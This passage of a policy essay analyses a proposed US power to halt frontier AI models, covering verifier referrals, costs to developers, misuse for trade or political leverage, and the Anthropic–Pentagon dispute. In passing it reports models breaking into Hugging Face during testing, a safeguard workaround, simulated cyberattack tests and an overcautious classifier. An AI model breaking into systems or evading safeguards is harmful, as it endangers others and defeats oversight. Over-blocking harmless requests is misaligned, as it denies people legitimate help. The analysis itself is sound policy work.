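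An official could also keep citing an incident for months after the developer has fixed its cause, whereas a Secretary who relied on a forecast of harm would need a new finding to renew his order. But the strongest objection to waiting for an incident is that the first one may be the catastrophe. Useful warnings can come before a release, as when OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face during testing, but nobody can count on getting one.

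If the only aim were to prevent misuse, a computing rule that applied equally to everyone would be the best of these. The FRONTIER Act's sponsors want something more precise that can stop one dangerous model before it does harm. Officials would have to rely on tests to do that, and much depends on who runs them.

### What an independent referral would add

The FRONTIER Act would create a market in licensed companies, called independent verification organisations, that assess frontier developers. Fathom (2026), a non-profit that has promoted the idea, argues that AI is hard to measure and changes faster than any law. It wants competing verifiers that can improve their methods, and a government that can revoke the licence of any verifier whose work proves inadequate.

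Each very large developer would have to hire a verifier and give it access to staff, systems and unredacted records. The verifier would report at least every six months. If it found that a model's inadequate safeguards posed an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have to refer the matter to the Secretary within 72 hours. The Secretary could issue an order without a referral, but whether there was one could help outsiders judge his motives.

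Suppose, using invented numbers, that 80 of every 100 stop orders respond to a genuine danger and 20 are pretexts. Before looking at the evidence, an outsider should give any one order a 20 per cent chance of being a pretext. The Secretary then publishes a detailed technical reason for the order. If he would have given an equally persuasive reason whether or not the order was a pretext, the outsider learns nothing from it and should still put the chance at 20 per cent.

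Now suppose that verifiers make a referral in 80 per cent of the genuine cases and, through error or pressure, in 10 per cent of the pretextual ones. That gives 64 genuine orders with a referral and two pretexts with one. The chance that an order with a referral is a pretext is therefore:

0.2 × 0.1 / (0.2 × 0.1 + 0.8 × 0.8) = 0.02 / 0.66, or about 3 per cent

On the same numbers, 16 orders without a referral would be genuine and 18 would be pretexts, so the chance of a pretext would be much higher, at about 53 per cent. Congress could therefore let the Secretary act without a referral but make such orders expire sooner, perhaps after 14 days. The Secretary could still respond to a danger that the verifier had missed, and the verifier would have time to examine it.

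The calculation depends on verifiers being much more likely to report real dangers than false ones. If officials captured a verifier so thoroughly that it made referrals in 80 per cent of pretextual cases too, the chance of a pretext would go back up to 20 per cent. Partial capture, with referrals in 40 per cent of pretextual cases, would raise it to about 11 per cent.

Officials could capture the verifiers, because the Under Secretary, whom the Secretary appoints, would issue and revoke their licences. The bill also gives verifiers a reason to raise too many alarms. A verifier could lose its licence if a model it had assessed proved unsafe, unless it had already identified the problem and recommended an adequate remedy, but the bill lists no similar penalty for a false alarm. The Under Secretary could also demand extra assessments, for example to validate earlier findings, and repeated requests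 might eventually produce an alarming finding.

Developers would have influence as well, since they would choose which verifier to hire. A verifier that often referred its clients to the Secretary might lose business. If verifiers became so cautious that they referred only 20 per cent of genuine dangers and 5 per cent of pretextual ones, the lack of a referral would raise the chance of a pretext only from 20 per cent to about 23 per cent. The bill tries to limit this influence through conflict-of-interest rules and by requiring the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, to report each year on verifiers' independence from the industry. The report would not have to cover their independence from the Secretary.

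The Secretary could issue some stop orders when there is no verifier to consult. Only developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years would have to hire a verifier, but smaller developers could also receive stop orders. Even the largest developers would have a year to hire one after the Under Secretary licensed the first suitable verifier, but the Secretary could issue orders without waiting. If the Under Secretary were slow to license one, the Secretary could operate without this check for a long time. The public might not hear about referrals either, although state attorneys general could ask to receive them.

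Fathom wants the government to have more ways to make companies fix problems before a catastrophe is imminent. This might prevent some emergencies and give verifiers more practice. It would also let officials pressure companies over less serious problems, where a genuine concern is probably even harder to tell from a pretext.

A referral is also better evidence of danger than of motive. Suppose verifiers refer three companies in the same month for similar faults, and the Secretary stops only one. The danger at that company may be real, but the referral does not show why he spared the other two. It also does not justify renewing the order six months later, after the developer has changed its safeguards. Outsiders would need to compare how he treated all three companies over time and ask what he might gain from stopping the one he chose.

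## Use as trade leverage and industrial policy

Under the FRONTIER Act, a Secretary of Commerce might have to give written reasons for a stop order and defend it at a hearing. Privately threatening an order would require neither, and outsiders would see only that the developer had changed its plans. The developer could have reason to comply even if it thought the Secretary was probably bluffing. If an order would cost it $3 billion and its executives put the chance of one after a refusal at 10 per cent, it would come out ahead by agreeing to any demand that cost less than $300 million.

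Informal pressure on technology companies already seems to work. OpenAI limited its release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request, about two weeks after Anthropic had lost two models to an order. In November, Nvidia's board said it did not intend to bring back Jensen Huang, who had resigned as chief executive over an affair with a suspected Chinese intelligence asset. Lau and colleagues report that the board reversed its decision within six days, after Trump and Vice President JD Vance pressed the directors to reinstate him. Trump had no legal power to choose Nvidia's chief executive. The directors may have had other reasons, since the company had lost roughly $1 trillion in market value, but they also knew that Nvidia needs export licences from Trump's administration.

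### What a suspension would cost

The industry is concentrated enough for a few such meetings to cover most of it. Newsday's (2026) report on the June G7 summit describes the United States and China as the world's only two major AI powers. The leaders of three of the most powerful companies, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, all attended the same lunch. A lot of other people's money also depends on these companies. *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations of the U.S. AI* (Graylin and Rosenwasser, 2026) puts the largest cloud companies' spending on AI infrastructure at about $725 billion in 2026, and cites projections of more than $1 trillion in total capital spending in 2027.

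We can roughly estimate what an order would cost one leading developer by assuming that the company earns $60 billion a year, that its next model would add $20 billion a year, and that the order idles 100,000 chips rented at $3 an hour each. The idle chips would then cost $7.2 million a day (100,000 × $3 × 24), and the delay to the new model would cost about $55 million a day ($20 billion ÷ 365). The last column assumes that a full 90-day final order follows a full 45-day provisional one.

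| Cost to the developer | 45 days | 90 days | 135 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Idle chips | $0.32 billion | $0.65 billion | $0.97 billion |
| Delayed sales of the next model | $2.47 billion | $4.93 billion | $7.40 billion |
| Total for a halt to training | $2.79 billion | $5.58 billion | $8.37 billion |
| Extra loss if existing models also go offline | $7.40 billion | $14.79 billion | $22.19 billion |

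These totals could easily be wrong by a factor of two. The developer could move its chips to other work and would save the cost of running a model it couldn't sell, but customers who left might not return. The delayed sales are a real loss only if a rival's next release ends the model's best months on the same date regardless of when the model launches, which seems likely in such a fast-moving market.

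The fines in the U.S. House of Representatives bill are small by comparison, at up to $10 million a day. If they were the only penalty, a developer could lose less by breaking an order than by obeying it. But anyone who wilfully violates an order could also go to prison for up to ten years, so executives would almost certainly obey.

A developer that asked on the first day for a hearing could reduce its losses a little. The Secretary would have to decide within 30 days, and the provisional order would lapse a week later unless he had replaced it with a final one. If it lapsed, the order would have lasted about 37 days instead of 45, saving the developer roughly $500 million on the figures above, but the Secretary would still have had five weeks to negotiate.

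### Restricting a model in one country

An order would work as trade leverage only if it harmed a particular country. The FRONTIER Act would let the Secretary issue such an order, because its partial orders can single out groups of people and "particular means or channels of access". He could cut off one country's users, or only its government, without affecting anyone else's access.

Suppose the administration wants a country to drop its tax on digital services. The Secretary could proceed like this:

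1. Tests show that a new model gives unusually good help with cyberattacks, which is true of several models.
2. He issues a provisional order that suspends access in that country, on the grounds that criminals there could easily open accounts under false names.
3. The order states that he will lift it once the developer checks users' identities under a security agreement between the two governments.
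4. Diplomats negotiate the security agreement and the tax in the same talks.
5. The country drops the tax, both sides sign the agreement, and the Secretary lifts the order.

The written order would be entirely about cyberattacks, and some of its reasoning might be sound.

Parts of section 8 deal with how an order ends. If the developer could remove the danger through corrective action, the order must describe that action. The Secretary could not list a change in a foreign government's tax policy, because the action must reduce the risk and be something the developer itself can do. But the bill also lets the Secretary issue an order even when corrective action is available.

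The order must also state the criteria for lifting it, but the bill does not expressly require those criteria to concern the danger or to be within the developer's control. A court would probably expect some connection to the danger, but a criterion requiring an agreement on identity checks would have one. Congress could close this gap by adding a sentence that limits the criteria to facts about the model, its safeguards and its users.

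Finally, the Secretary must lift an order, wholly or in part, once the criteria are met or the work would no longer present an imminent catastrophic risk. The second condition helps the developer even if the Secretary has set unreasonable criteria. The developer could apply for release at any time and would get an answer within 14 days. But the Secretary would be judging his own order, and he could summarily reject a second application that contained no important new facts. If he were waiting for a trade concession, he could say that the risk remained.

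The developer might not contest the order very hard either. If the country provided 2 per cent of the developer's $60 billion in annual revenue, a 45-day suspension there would cost the company about $150 million, compared with $7.4 billion for a worldwide one. Most of the harm would fall on foreign customers, and the bill gives them no right to a hearing. In this respect, an order used for trade leverage would be much more like a sanction than an order to halt a company's main training run would be.

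Orders against training provide less trade leverage, because a foreign government will seldom make concessions over a model that nobody has used yet. An order could still provide some if it stopped a developer from fine-tuning a model for a foreign ministry, or excluded a country's citizens from a training project. Graylin and Rosenwasser report that foreign-born people make up as much as 70 per cent of technical staff at the leading American laboratories, so an order that excluded all of them could delay a training run almost as much as an order to halt it. But most of the trade leverage in section 8 comes from its power over finished models.

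### How other governments reacted in June

The June order against Anthropic gave other governments some idea of how such leverage could affect them. Thomas Regnier, the European Commission's spokesperson for technological sovereignty, said that emergency measures must "not be discriminatory against partners", according to The Decoder's *Anthropic shutdown sparks sovereignty debate across Europe*. Andrea Renda of the Centre for European Policy Studies told Fortune (2026) that the other six G7 members were "quite annoyed and upset". French President Emmanuel Macron thought it was good that American officials recognised the dangers of frontier models, but called the order a "strictly nationalist" reaction.

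Others were more worried about depending on the United States at all. Al Carns, a British MP who had resigned as armed forces minister that week, said British companies had been testing the model and British hospitals had been piloting it, according to Antena 3's *Politicienii europeni, după blocarea accesului la Anthropic*. The French AI and Digital Council compared the order to October 2019, when Adobe suspended its services in Venezuela after Trump signed an executive order. A Politico article relayed by 24 Chasa's *Политико: Ограниченията на САЩ за Anthropic оголиха зависимостта на ЕС от AI* said Trump's behaviour over Greenland and the EU–US trade deal had already made Europeans want to rely less on American technology.

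The June order was probably not an attempt at trade leverage. It barred the citizens of every foreign country, which is a poor way to pressure any one of them, and another article in Fortune (2026) suggested that it might have had less to do with foreign use than with Anthropic. But foreign governments responded as if access were now negotiable. Bloomberg Government's *Macron Seeks Way Around Trump’s Ban on Anthropic’s AI Models* (2026) reports that Macron promised more money for French AI and discussed with Amodei how to get access through "trusted partners".

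The Decoder reports that Paul Röttger of the Oxford Internet Institute doubts Europe can build competing models. He would rather secure access through contracts, tied to investment in data centres and backed by credible trade threats. This may be good advice for Europe, but if European negotiators offer something for access, American officials will learn how much Europe values it and may be tempted to withhold it again.

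An article from CEPA, a think tank on US-European relations, calls AI access "a foreign policy lever" that Washington can use alone and with immediate effect. Using it may make it less effective, though. In CSIS's *Anthropic and the Export Control Dilemma*, William Reinsch, who once ran export controls at the Commerce Department, says that strict controls encourage buyers to switch to alternatives and encourage other countries to develop them. His earlier examples include night vision equipment, commercial satellites and encryption.

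Graylin and Rosenwasser think this has already begun with AI. The day after the June order, the Chinese laboratory Z.ai released a model that anyone could download, and a day later Rio de Janeiro's city government published one built on a Chinese model. A Japanese laboratory advertised a model free of "the risk of export controls". Graylin and Rosenwasser call all three announcements responses to American policy. In the first two cases, only the timing and advertising could have been a response, since nobody trains a large model in a day or two. They also report that on OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many different models, Chinese open models rose from under 2 per cent of traffic in late 2024 to about 61 per cent of usage among the top models in 2026. Much of that rise must have come before June, and OpenRouter's customers can easily switch models.

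Still, an official who understood this would have a reason to use trade leverage sparingly. He would have less reason to avoid private threats, because customers who never hear of a threat won't look for another supplier.

### Influence over investment, ownership and location

Training matters much more for industrial policy. A developer's future depends on its next model, so it will accept burdensome conditions to keep a training run going. Many of these conditions could look like security measures.

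The location of data centres is the easiest example. A hostile government might steal a dangerous model's weights from a poorly guarded site, so a Secretary could suspend training at a site abroad until the developer meets a security standard that only certain American sites can satisfy. This might be a sensible precaution, but it would also bring construction jobs, tax revenue and demand for electricity to whichever state won the project. To tell whether the order was a secondary use, outsiders would need to know whether the Secretary would have accepted an equally secure site in Canada.

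The sale of US Steel is a close precedent outside AI. In June 2025, after a national security review, Trump allowed Japan's Nippon Steel to buy the company on condition that the government received a "golden share", which lets it veto decisions such as closing plants and moving jobs abroad. Three months later, US Steel dropped a plan to stop processing steel at a plant in Illinois, reportedly after Lutnick warned its chief executive that the government would use the veto. The review was supposed to protect national security, but officials used the threat of the resulting veto to protect jobs at one plant.

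Ownership is harder to present as a safety measure, because a model does not become less dangerous when the government buys shares in its developer. An official could only get shares through a separate bargain, which is roughly what happened at Intel. On 7 August 2025, Trump demanded that Intel's chief executive, Lip-Bu Tan, resign because of his ties to Chinese companies. Tan met Trump a few days later, and on 22 August Intel agreed to sell the government a stake of just under 10 per cent for $8.9 billion. Tan kept his job, and Trump later said that Tan had come in wanting to keep it and had ended up giving the country $10 billion.

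About $5.7 billion of the $8.9 billion came from grants that the government had already awarded to Intel under a 2022 law to support chip factories, and the rest came from a programme to make secure chips for the military. The terms were fairly mild. The government took no seat on the board and agreed to vote with the directors on most matters. It also received the right to buy another 5 per cent if Intel gave up majority ownership of its manufacturing business, which discourages the company from selling it. Intel was short of money and may have welcomed the deal, so it is only partly a case of coercion, but officials did turn grants that Congress had voted for into shares.

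Graylin and Rosenwasser note that the Chinese state holds golden shares in leading AI firms, and mention a bill from Bernie Sanders that would give the public a 50 per cent stake in frontier laboratories. A Secretary who got 5 per cent of a company by hinting at a stop order would lack the congressional approval that a stake under Sanders's bill would have.

#### Charging for permission to sell chips

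The Nvidia chip deals are the clearest evidence that an administration may lift a national security restriction in return for payment. In August 2025, Nvidia and AMD agreed to give the government 15 per cent of their revenue from certain chip sales to China in exchange for export licences. In December, Trump said that Nvidia could sell a more powerful chip, the H200, to approved Chinese customers if the government received 25 per cent. Lau and colleagues say Trump's decision followed months of lobbying by Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang.

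The legal basis was awkward because the Constitution forbids taxes on exports and the export-control statute forbids fees for licence applications. In January 2026 the administration instead imposed a 25 per cent import tariff under Section 232. The tariff applies when the chips, which are made in Taiwan, enter the United States on their way to China.

The scheme seems to have raised little money. Lau and colleagues report that the Commerce Department had approved nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese buyers by 11 May 2026, but none had shipped. Nvidia says it has since halted H200 shipments to China. If the chips had sold for $30,000 each, a 25 per cent charge would have raised about $6.6 billion. Graylin and Rosenwasser explain that Beijing discouraged its own laboratories from buying the H200, to create demand for Chinese chips.

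The precedent is worrying even though the government has collected little. If a chip is too dangerous to sell to China, a payment to the US Treasury does not make it safer. The administration's defenders could reply that export control always balances security against commerce, and that taxpayers may as well share the profit when a sale is acceptable. That is a reasonable defence of a chip policy, but it would be a very poor defence of taking money to lift a stop order, which is lawful only while a model presents an imminent catastrophic risk. A Secretary who did so would be admitting either that the danger was not real or that he had sold permission to create it.

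He would therefore be more likely to ask for something he could present as a safety measure, such as a secure data centre in a particular state, or to make his request before any order had been issued. The deals with Intel and Nvidia at least became public, because Trump was proud of them. If a developer moved a data centre after a quiet warning, it could announce the move as a new investment and the Secretary could congratulate it, so the public might never learn of the warning.

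### Whether competition with China protects developers

The best reason to expect restraint is that American officials want to beat China. If they believe the first country to build much more capable AI will gain a lasting advantage, they will be reluctant to stop their own leading companies. They would also worry about hurting the economy, because investors have already spent so much on AI. The June order is consistent with this, since the administration restored both models within weeks.

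Graylin and Rosenwasser dispute the idea that any American restriction would let China win the AI race. They point out that China makes companies pass a security assessment before they offer a model to the public, that more than 700 models had completed the required filing by the end of 2025, and that Beijing's discouragement of H200 purchases does not look like an effort to race ahead regardless of the consequences. They may well be right, but American officials' belief in the race restrains them from halting a developer, whether or not that belief is true. If they came to agree with Graylin and Rosenwasser, they would have one less reason to hold back.

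Even officials who believe the country is in an AI race with China might halt one company. Suppose three American developers are within two months of each other. If a Secretary stops one of them for 45 days, the other two continue and the country loses very little, but the stopped company loses perhaps $2.8 billion and its place among the leaders. The country would lose much more if that company were a year ahead of everyone else. Competition with China therefore protects a clear leader from a halt more than it protects one of several close rivals. It gives foreign customers almost no protection, because cutting them off does not slow training.

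The race with China partly protects companies against threats. A threat that succeeds does not slow the country down, so officials have little reason not to try one. However, executives know that the government wants to beat China, and they may decide that the Secretary is bluffing. If this reduces their estimate of the chance of a 45-day order from 10 per cent to 2 per cent, the most they should give up falls from about $280 million to about $56 million. That is still enough to influence where a company builds or whom it sells to. The June order probably made such threats more believable, because few people had expected the government to take a leading American product offline.

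The AI race with China can also give officials a reason to make demands. An official who thinks the country must win will want data centres at home, control over which foreigners get the best models, and perhaps a public share in the companies. He may regard these aims as part of national security and see nothing improper in using a stop power to pursue them. So the race makes long, complete halts unlikely, but it may make threats more common.

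Developers also have some leverage. The government needs their models and fears that their troubles would hurt the stock market, and a company could publicise a threat or take it to friendly members of Congress. Lau and colleagues describe a case in which Nvidia may have helped a customer by intervening. Commerce Department agents spent months investigating Megaspeed, a major buyer of Nvidia's chips, for suspected smuggling, until Nvidia's lawyers contacted them and the case moved to the Justice Department. A Commerce spokesman said the department had followed proper procedure. Such influence might protect a developer from an order that the public needs as well as from a bad one.

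Congress could make bargains harder to strike by forbidding the government to accept money, shares or investment promises from a developer while an order is in force and for a year afterwards. It could also require the Secretary to record every discussion with a company about a possible order. The ban would have stopped a deal like Intel's if the deal had followed an order. The record would help with threats only if officials kept it honestly or if executives reported conversations that both sides would prefer to keep quiet.

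## Use for content control and competitive advantage

Fine-tuning and reinforcement learning determine most of what a model will say and refuse to say. These last stages can take weeks, while the original training run takes months, so a 45-day provisional order could cover much of them. An official who wanted a model to give different answers about an election would have the most leverage at this point, because the developer would have paid for the expensive part of training but would have no new model to sell yet.

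A political concession would be hard to spot. Each new version of a model answers many questions differently from the last, usually because of ordinary changes to the training data. Researchers could put the same questions to both versions, but they could not tell from a shift in the answers whether an official had asked for it.

American officials have already objected to political bias in chatbots' answers. In July 2025, Missouri's attorney general, Andrew Bailey, wrote to Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Meta to complain that chatbots had ranked Trump last among recent presidents on antisemitism. He suggested that such answers might be deceptive business practices. Two weeks later, Trump signed an executive order called *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*. It requires agencies to buy only language models that are "truth-seeking" and ideologically neutral, and it names diversity,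 equity and inclusion as an ideology that distorts answers. A supplier that breaks these terms may have to pay for removing its model.

The executive order is much milder than a stop order because the government is acting as a customer, and the order says officials should hesitate to regulate models in the private market. A developer can also build a separate version for the government. But an official who regarded "woke" answers as a public danger could use a stop power to influence the version everyone else uses.

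### China's combined review

In China, the same review covers safety and political content. Under rules from 2023, a company must pass a security assessment before it offers the public a generative AI service that could influence public opinion. A technical standard from February 2024 lists 31 risks to test for. The first group covers breaches of "core socialist values", such as inciting subversion or damaging the country's image. Other groups cover discrimination, trade secrets, privacy and unreliable answers in fields such as medicine.

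The company writes at least 2,000 test questions covering all 31 risks. The model must refuse at least 95 per cent of a set of forbidden questions and no more than 5 per cent of a set of acceptable ones. The acceptable questions include some about China's political system and history, so a model can't pass by refusing every question about politics. The standard also requires developers to reject a source of training data if more than 5 per cent of a sample is illegal or harmful, which extends political control to training.

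Chinese regulators openly included political control from the start, so none of this is mission drift. But it shows why combining security and political reviews is dangerous. An office that judges the risks of both epidemics and subversion can delay a model for political reasons and call the delay a security matter.

### What the FRONTIER Act's definitions would block

The FRONTIER Act would make it hard to control political content through a written order. A Secretary who disliked a model's answers about an election would have to connect them with the kind of incident the Act counts as catastrophic, which includes a very damaging cyberattack but not persuading voters.

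The U.S. House of Representatives bill also excludes risks from information already available "in a substantially similar form" elsewhere. This protects answers about history, news and most political opinions. It offers less protection for answers about biology and hacking, where the law is meant to control some content. An order that made a model refuse every question about breaking into phones would hinder criminals, but also a journalist investigating police spyware. Honest caution can also block legitimate questions. The classifier that Anthropic added to Fable 5 after the June order blocks a larger number of harmless requests, though there is no sign that anyone wanted to silence the people making them.

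The exclusion applies only if the other source is something "other than a foundation model", so it does not cover an answer that three rival chatbots give but that is not on any website. This limit makes sense, because otherwise one careless developer's model could exempt everyone else's. However, it might let a Secretary order one company to suppress an answer that its competitors' models still give.

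These definitions also apply only to what the Secretary puts in writing. He could issue a sound order about cyberattacks, then complain about the model's politics when the developer meets with him to discuss lifting the order.

### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

The closest American precedent is a dispute between Anthropic and the Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War. The dispute concerned what a model would do for the military, not the model's political opinions, but officials applied a security label to a company whose policies they rejected. *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, sets out the facts, most of which neither side disputed.

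American defence and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's model Claude since 2024. Anthropic's terms barred the Defence Department from using it for mass surveillance of Americans or for lethal autonomous warfare, in which a machine kills without a person deciding. The department was evidently comfortable with these limits at first. It gave Anthropic a Top Secret clearance after an 18-month review and, in July 2025, an agreement worth up to $200 million.

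In autumn 2025, the department asked Anthropic to accept "all lawful uses". The company dropped most of its restrictions but kept those two. It argued that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous weapons, and that the lawmakers who wrote existing law did not anticipate what AI could do with data about Americans. Amodei repeatedly offered to help the department move to another supplier.

The department also had a serious argument. Hegseth said no supplier would hold a veto over the department. Emil Michael, the under secretary who negotiated with Amodei, said Anthropic's leaders had told him officials would have to call the company in real time to request an exception. A commander could reasonably find that requirement intolerable. The America First Policy Institute, a think tank aligned with Trump, argues in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* that a supplier's ability to withhold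 critical technology is an operational risk even if the supplier intends no sabotage.

The two sides may have disagreed less about how AI should be used than about who should set the limits. Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict* quotes Pentagon spokesman Sean Parnell as saying that the department did not want to use AI for mass surveillance of Americans or for weapons that operate without human involvement.

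On 24 February 2026, Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to agree. If it refused, he threatened to declare the company a supply-chain risk, or perhaps to use the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without restrictions. These threats are hard to reconcile, since the first implies that Claude is dangerous and the second that it is indispensable. Amodei publicly refused on 26 February. The next afternoon, Trump called Anthropic a "radical left, woke company" and told every federal agency to stop using its technology. Hegseth then announced that no military contractor could do any business with Anthropic.

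The formal designation, dated 3 March, was narrower and covered military procurement. It relied on a four-page memo from Michael, who warned that Anthropic might disable or alter Claude during a war. A day later, Michael emailed Amodei about the contract they were still negotiating and wrote, "I think we are very close here."

### Two courts, two statutes

Hegseth had relied on two laws, so Anthropic sued in two courts. They reached opposite results.

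| | Federal court in California | Federal appeals court in Washington (D.C. Circuit) |
|---|---|---|
| Law | 10 U.S.C. 3252 | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
| Who might cause the risk | An "adversary" | "Any person" |
| Ruling | Unlawful, 27 August | Lawful by two votes to one, 25 September |
| Why officials acted | To punish public criticism | Anthropic refused a contract term |
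| Steps that officials skipped | Harmed Anthropic's case | Harmless error |

In California, Judge Rita Lin concluded that officials had failed to show they would have done the same if Anthropic had never criticised them in public. Showing that they could have was not enough. The restrictions had been in place for two years without anyone calling them a security risk, and Hegseth first threatened the designation after the dispute had reached the newspapers. Michael complained in his memo that Anthropic was behaving in an "increasingly hostile manner through the press". Anthropic also gave unrebutted evidence that it could not reach, change or switch off a model already running on military systems. Lin found unlawful retaliation under the First Amendment, but said the department was free to choose another supplier.

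The D.C. Circuit majority found no connection between the designation and Anthropic's public advocacy, according to Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA*. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) explains that the judges asked only whether Hegseth's finding was reasonable, and resolved ambiguities in the government's favour because the case involved national security. The majority cited evidence that Claude had refused researchers' questions at one agency and that Anthropic had objected to a possible military operation. Lin had given similar evidence little weight. The agency had been using the ordinary commercial version of Claude, and Anthropic had promptly fixed the problem. Amodei had also told the department that he did not object to the operation. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson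 dissented, reading the 2018 law as requiring malicious intent.

Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case on 13 October. Seventeen former national security officials supported the request, writing that "conclusion first and justification later is the hallmark of pretext" (MeriTalk, *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement*). The government opposed a rehearing on 18 November, arguing that the case raised no broadly significant legal questions (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Two days later, with the petition still pending, Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that the full court would probably grant it. Lin's injunction blocks one of the two designations, and the other remains in force.

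Lin's account of the motive seems more convincing, because Hegseth announced the decision four days before he formally made it, while his own under secretary was still trying to close a deal. The majority was right that an army needs to know whether its software will work, but the department could have met that need by buying from another supplier. It did not need to bar a company that makes boots for the army from using Claude in its accounts department, as Hegseth's announcement did. The announcement therefore fails the test of whether the government would have acted in the same form without the secondary benefit, even if the concern about reliability was genuine.

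#### What the rulings mean for a stop power

The wording of the two laws mattered a great deal, because the law about adversaries did not cover Anthropic but the law about "any person" did. The FRONTIER Act, like the second law, does not require hostile intent. Such a requirement would make little sense, since a well-meaning company can build a dangerous model, but leaving it out removes a limit that protected Anthropic in California.

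The majority also accepted that the way Anthropic trained Claude could constrain military operations even if the company could not alter the model afterwards, so refusals that a developer trains into a model can count as a security risk. A Commerce Secretary might apply this reasoning to the FRONTIER Act, which covers a model "evading control" by its developer or a user. If the user were a military commander and the model refused an instruction in battle, the Secretary could say that the refusal put more than 50 lives at risk. This reading is strained, because a model that follows its developer's rules is not evading anyone's control, but a court that resolved doubts in the government's favour might still accept it.

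A developer challenging a stop order would have one advantage that Anthropic lacked in Washington, because a stop order is plainly regulation, and the government has less freedom when it regulates a private business than when it chooses what to buy. However, Lin could identify the motive partly because Trump and Hegseth had published it on social media. If officials were more discreet, a court would have much less evidence of their motive.

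### The exclusion for lawful federal activity

After this dispute, some readers of the FRONTIER Act worried about another exclusion. The bill's definition of catastrophic risk leaves out any risk from "lawful activity of the Federal Government". If the army lawfully put a frontier model in an autonomous weapon that might kill hundreds of people, the definition would not cover that risk. A Secretary could halt a model because criminals might misuse it, but ignore the army's use of the same model.

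Others think the exclusion is harmless because the sponsors copied the definition almost word for word from SB 53, a 2025 California law that requires developers to publish safety plans and report incidents. New York's RAISE Act uses much the same definition. The wording so predates the Pentagon dispute, and a Commerce Secretary was never likely to stop the army. The exclusion might even help a developer in Anthropic's position. If the Secretary claimed that a model's refusals endangered soldiers, the developer could reply that the danger came from a lawful military operation.

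The origin of the wording is reassuring about the sponsors' motives, but not about its effect. A state has little power over federal operations, so in California the exclusion mostly restated an existing limit. In a federal stop power, it would help decide whose models the Secretary could stop. Suppose two companies train equally dangerous models, one for the public and one for the Pentagon. The Secretary could stop the first and say that the risk from the second came from lawful federal use. This would be a poor reason to exempt the second company's training, because the company does the training and a thief could steal either model. Congress could prevent this exemption by stating that government contractors remain subject to stop orders.

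### How a halt helps rivals

Any order against one developer helps its competitors, whatever the Secretary intends. Suppose one company plans to release a model on 1 March and a close rival plans to release a similar one on 1 April. The first company expects to have the better product for a month. A 45-day order delays its release to 15 April, so the rival leads for two weeks instead. If a 90-day final order follows, the release moves to mid-July, when the rival may be close to finishing its next model. By then, many customers will have signed contracts and built their software around the rival's product.

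The Pentagon dispute shows how quickly customers react. More than 100 business customers contacted Anthropic with doubts about working with it. One partner with a multi-million-dollar annual contract switched to a competitor's model for its work with the Food and Drug Administration. Anthropic told the court that the full restrictions could reduce its 2026 revenue by several billion dollars, though that is a litigant's estimate of its own losses.

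OpenAI announced its own deal with the Pentagon within hours of the ban, but this does not show that OpenAI had encouraged the ban. Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* lists a brief supporting Anthropic from employees of OpenAI and Google, who were acting in a personal capacity. A company that profits from an order against its rival also has to consider that it might receive a similar order later.

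### When a competitor reports the flaw

A rival can report a flaw itself rather than wait for an official to act. The June order against Anthropic began with a report from another company, although accounts differ. Constantin (2026), in *Amazon's CEO reportedly triggered the government crackdown*, says Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, told officials what his researchers had found. Financial Express' *How an Amazon warning likely triggered US crackdown on Anthropic’s AI model* cites a Politico report that Amazon raised its concerns the day before the order and that, according to one source, the government had asked it for feedback. Amazon told Fortune only that governments often seek its advice on security risks.

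Financial Express relays accounts from Politico and Fortune that describe only Amazon's part. Amazon's role is therefore fairly well supported, but the claim that five other companies also found a workaround depends on the officials who defended the order to Fox Business.

Amazon competes with Anthropic by building its own models, and it rents computing power to OpenAI. But it also invests in Anthropic and sells access to Claude, so the order probably cost it money, which makes deliberate sabotage unlikely. A company that only competed with Anthropic would have had more to gain from making the same call.

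Such a report can be accurate and still mislead, because any leading developer can test a competitor's public model, will probably find a flaw, and has no reason to mention that its own model has the same one. In June, the R Street Institute claimed that the technique the government had cited also worked on OpenAI's GPT-5.5. *Mythos and Fable can make us all safer*, by Mozilla's chief technology officer, Raffi Krikorian, cites tests by Britain's AI Security Institute in which GPT-5.5 completed a simulated cyberattack in two of ten attempts and Anthropic's Mythos Preview did so in three. Ten attempts are far too few to rank the models, and Mythos Preview predates the two models in the order. Still, officials should have had such comparisons before they restricted one company's products.

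Banning reports from competitors would be foolish, because they have the skill to find serious flaws and pay for the search themselves. Congress could instead require the Secretary to record who reported a flaw and what they stood to gain, and to test comparable models for the same flaw. Both measures would be harder to apply to models in training. Competitors cannot examine an unfinished model, so reports would more often come from former employees or from the cloud companies that host the training, some of which build competing models.

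### Thresholds that favour some companies

The FRONTIER Act's computing threshold protects small companies from stop orders only until they train their first frontier model. A new company that reaches that point may be more vulnerable to an order than an established competitor. Renting 100,000 idle chips for the full length of a provisional order and a final order would cost about $970 million. A start-up with $1 billion in the bank and no other products to sell might not survive that, while a large developer could keep selling its existing models.

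Revenue thresholds can exempt companies for reasons unrelated to danger. Because the AI Kill Switch Act counts only revenue from the technology itself, a company such as Meta, which makes most of its money from advertising, might argue that it falls below the $500 million threshold even if its models are as capable as Anthropic's. A fixed rule is still safer than letting officials choose which companies to cover, because competitors can see the exemption and ask Congress to close it.

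### Legal protections and their limits

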